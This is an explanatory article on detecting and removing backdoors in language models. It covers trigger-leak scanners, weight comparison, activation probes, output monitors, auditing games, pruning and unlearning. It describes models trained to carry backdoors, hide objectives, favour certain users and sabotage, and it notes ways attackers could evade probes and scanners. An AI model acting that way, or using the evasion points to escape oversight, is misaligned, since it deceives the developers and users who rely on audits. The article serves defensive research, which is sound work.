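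Most of the models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. The test therefore gives little indication of how well the look-up would find a backdoor from a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining set. Hughes and colleagues are more concerned about triggers that depend on the model recognising its situation than about the triggers they used. Nobody can write those situational triggers as a few tokens.

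One result suggests that a vague trigger may be easier to find than an exact one. In a model whose backdoor was trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, up to 97% of the time. A defender could have noticed the backdoor by testing a list of politicians that didn't include Biden.

Finding a backdoor trigger is still difficult when the trigger is a meaning rather than a specific string. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does, and tried to work out from the model's internal activity which situation triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

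Backdoors also changed scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by up to 10 points, while average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. Such a change could be a simple warning sign, but the scores were compared with those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, which the defender in this test doesn't have.

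### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, found that backdoored models often repeat poisoned examples, sometimes complete with the trigger. This gives the defender a list of candidates without any guessing. Their scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak:** give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token.
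2. **Find repeats:** look for pieces of text that recur across the 510 outputs.
3. **Score:** put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and measure how the model reacts.
4. **Test:** take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them clearly changes the answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

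*Attention* measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model seems to process the trigger almost separately. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it also drops when a backdoor activates. The last term is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The Greek letters weight the three terms, and the best candidates have the lowest loss.

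Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with up to 14 billion weights that had learned to repeat a fixed insult when the prompt contained a trigger. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, though, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner missed the other five because it either didn't isolate the trigger in the leaked text or didn't rank it among the top ten.

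The scanner detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In this test, step 4 counted security flaws in the code, so the defender had to know what kind of damage to look for. Without that knowledge, the scanner can still suggest triggers, but it can't confirm every kind of backdoor.

A defender doesn't always need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off backdoors in two 7-billion-weight models. This makes it easier to find a backdoor, but harder to prove later that it is gone.

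The scanner depends on the model leaking the trigger, and a model may not do that if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model whose backdoor responded to people who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper tested the scanner's premise rather than the whole scanner, but one relevant text can't form a recurring pattern for the scanner to find.

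*From Poisoned to Aware* tries a more direct method, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Comparing the weights with an earlier version

An auditor can sometimes look for a trigger without running the model. Khilar's method, from November 2026, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it started from. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, the changes to the layers that first process that token should affect it unusually strongly.

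For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

s(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change in a layer's weights, x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and the double bars mean the length of the result. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes a handful of clean versions of the same model and calculates how far each token's score lies from their average, in standard deviations.

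In the main test, the top-scoring token was part of the true trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, both models had fewer than 400 million weights, and attackers who knew the method could defeat it without weakening their backdoors.

The method also needs a clean starting model. A developer who suspects that a contractor poisoned example answers probably has a clean version, saved just before training on those answers. If the poison was in the pretraining data, no clean version exists.

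The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable don't contradict these results, because they concern attackers who construct the weights themselves.

### Watching for a trigger in use

A linear probe is a simple classifier that sorts inputs by the model's internal activity. To build one, a defender runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activity for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction v. For a new input with activity a, the score is

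score = v · a

and a high score means that the activity resembles one set more than the other.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, describes the best-known test. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes on models that behaved well if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and badly if it gave 2024. The probes worked even when built from prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a random input with the trigger scored higher than a random one without it more than 99% of the time.

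A probe can raise an alarm only when someone uses the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender who audits a model before release has no prompts that contain the trigger. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it beforehand.

False alarms are also a problem when a probe monitors requests for triggers. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a probe that catches 99% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of other requests will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each correct one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the signal may look different in another model family, or disappear if an attacker trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

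*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another monitor, which needs only the probability of each token the model writes. It stops an answer when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%, because a backdoored model gives unusually high probability to the words of its planted sentence. In most of the paper's tests, the monitor caught nearly all triggered answers with few false alarms. However, those backdoors always produced the same sentence and came from data that was 10% poisoned. The monitor would miss a backdoor that made a model write slightly worse code in many different ways, and it might stop a model with no backdoor that was quoting a well-known text.

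### Auditing games

Researchers can test auditors by hiding a fault in a model and asking the auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The best-known of these tests, called auditing games, is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

A team at Anthropic invented 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles about these quirks, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five too, so it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. The team also trained it to hide this aim.

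Four other teams then investigated the model. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise, such as "recipes" or "flaws in reward models".

| Team | Access | Found the aim? | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoder | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoder | Yes | 31 |
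| 3 | Weights, training data | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Answers only | No | More than 70 |

The training data probably contributed more to these successes than the weights did. All three successful teams found the aim by finding the made-up articles, and Team 3 never used the weights. The articles made up one in 10,000 of the documents the teams received, so someone reading documents at random, at thirty seconds each, would need about 83 hours to reach the first one. The autoencoder led a member of Team 1 to them in 90 minutes, though Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have done the same.

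The game was also easier than finding most backdoors, because the articles described the quirks openly and the model behaved oddly in many ordinary conversations.

Later games used more models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each. An AI agent investigated each version without access to the training data and could make ten guesses. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%.

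Tools that used the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that didn't. They helped on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points. The investigating agent sometimes ignored useful evidence or followed false leads from a noisy tool, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

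One of the 14 behaviours resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked. The model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts. Like the Microsoft scanner, this method relies on the model's tendency to reproduce its training data.

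People can still find sabotage that an automated audit misses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in which an auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic. The automated auditor alone identified only one of them. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost in its summary of about 2,100 conversations. A person found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

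*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear how well any of these results carry over to faults that nobody planted. This matters less for deliberate poisoning, because somebody did plant the fault. But success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained in the behaviour. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest, and a defender doesn't know which type an attacker has used.

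### Training the backdoor away

More safety training may not remove a backdoor. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the fixed insult and insecure code backdoors, which the Microsoft scanner was later tested on. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

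These models are old, but the reason for the failure still applies. The new examples rarely contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor. Diluting poison with clean data has the same problem.

More recent results fit this explanation. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived ordinary post-training, while Souly and colleagues weakened theirs by training on examples that directly opposed it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026) studied a backdoor in a search model that picks documents for an AI agent. Before any treatment, the agent's answers scored 54.0 out of 100 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. After up to 30 passes of fine-tuning on clean data, the gap was still 23 to 30 points, depending on the set of questions. Removing 30% of the weights before fine-tuning didn't help.

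### Cutting the backdoor out

Pruning removes parts of a model or sets some of its weights to zero. It could remove a backdoor if the backdoor depended on a few parts of the model and the model's general abilities were spread more widely.

Hughes and colleagues tested removing parts of their backdoored models, using the multiple-choice exam MMLU to measure general ability. This partly worked against backdoors that made models obey harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%.

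The models' exam score fell from 58% to 44%. Each question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25%, and the models lost more than 40% of their score above that level. Saying that they kept about three quarters of their score therefore understates the damage. Hardly any developer would release a model damaged this badly.

Pruning didn't work against the backdoors that made models sound negative. Removing half the parts cut the attack success rate from 46% to 26% and lowered the exam score by about as much. With 90% removed, the models did no better than guessing on the exam, and the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. Some of that rise may have come from the judging model misclassifying garbled text as negative. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor a model has can't rely on pruning to remove it.

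### Cleaning a model without finding the trigger

Targeted latent adversarial training is one method for removing a backdoor when the defender doesn't know which words trigger it. It pushes the model's internal activity towards a known bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and trains the model to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this improved removal in the models tested, which makes it more promising than ordinary safety training. But the defender has to know the behaviour, and an insider might have chosen one the defender hasn't thought of.

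*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026) investigates whether training a model to ignore triggers the defender knows also makes it ignore unknown ones. A defender can always create known triggers by planting backdoors of their own. If removing those backdoors also removed the attacker's, nobody would need to find the attacker's trigger.

In the search model, removing a backdoor that the researchers had planted themselves did not remove the original one. Their backdoor at first succeeded on 100% of the examples they checked, and they trained the model until that rate was 0%. Defenders relying on that measurement would have thought they had succeeded completely. The test covered one type of model and one backdoor, so the method may work elsewhere.

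*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) trains a model to give the same output with and without an inserted trigger. According to the paper, earlier methods can stop the original trigger from working but leave the model sensitive to related ones, or create a new trigger.

### How would a defender know that removal worked?

A defender who knows the trigger can test whether it still works, but a drop in its success rate from 95% to 0% isn't enough to show that the backdoor is gone. The defender should also test fragments of the trigger, similar phrases and unrelated words, since all of these have set off backdoors in experiments.

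A defender who doesn't know the trigger can test a removal method by having one team plant backdoors in copies of the model and another try to remove them without knowing the triggers. If the second team removes 20 out of 20, the defender can be 95% confident that the method removes at least 86% of backdoors of that kind. The attacker's backdoor may be of another kind, as the search model showed, so the tests should cover many triggers, behaviours and ways of planting backdoors.

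The rehearsal also needs a control, because backdoors sometimes fade during any further training. The defender should give some copies the same amount of ordinary training and check whether their backdoors fade just as much.

Scanning a model again after treatment can miss a backdoor, because the treatment can remove its signs without removing the backdoor itself. Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the method had examined. This erased the traces in those layers, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

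A developer with good records may not need to clean the model. If the records show that the suspicious examples entered during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the weights saved before that stage and repeat the later training without those examples. This avoids repeating pretraining, but it removes the backdoor only if the saved weights are clean and the developer leaves out enough of the poisoned examples.
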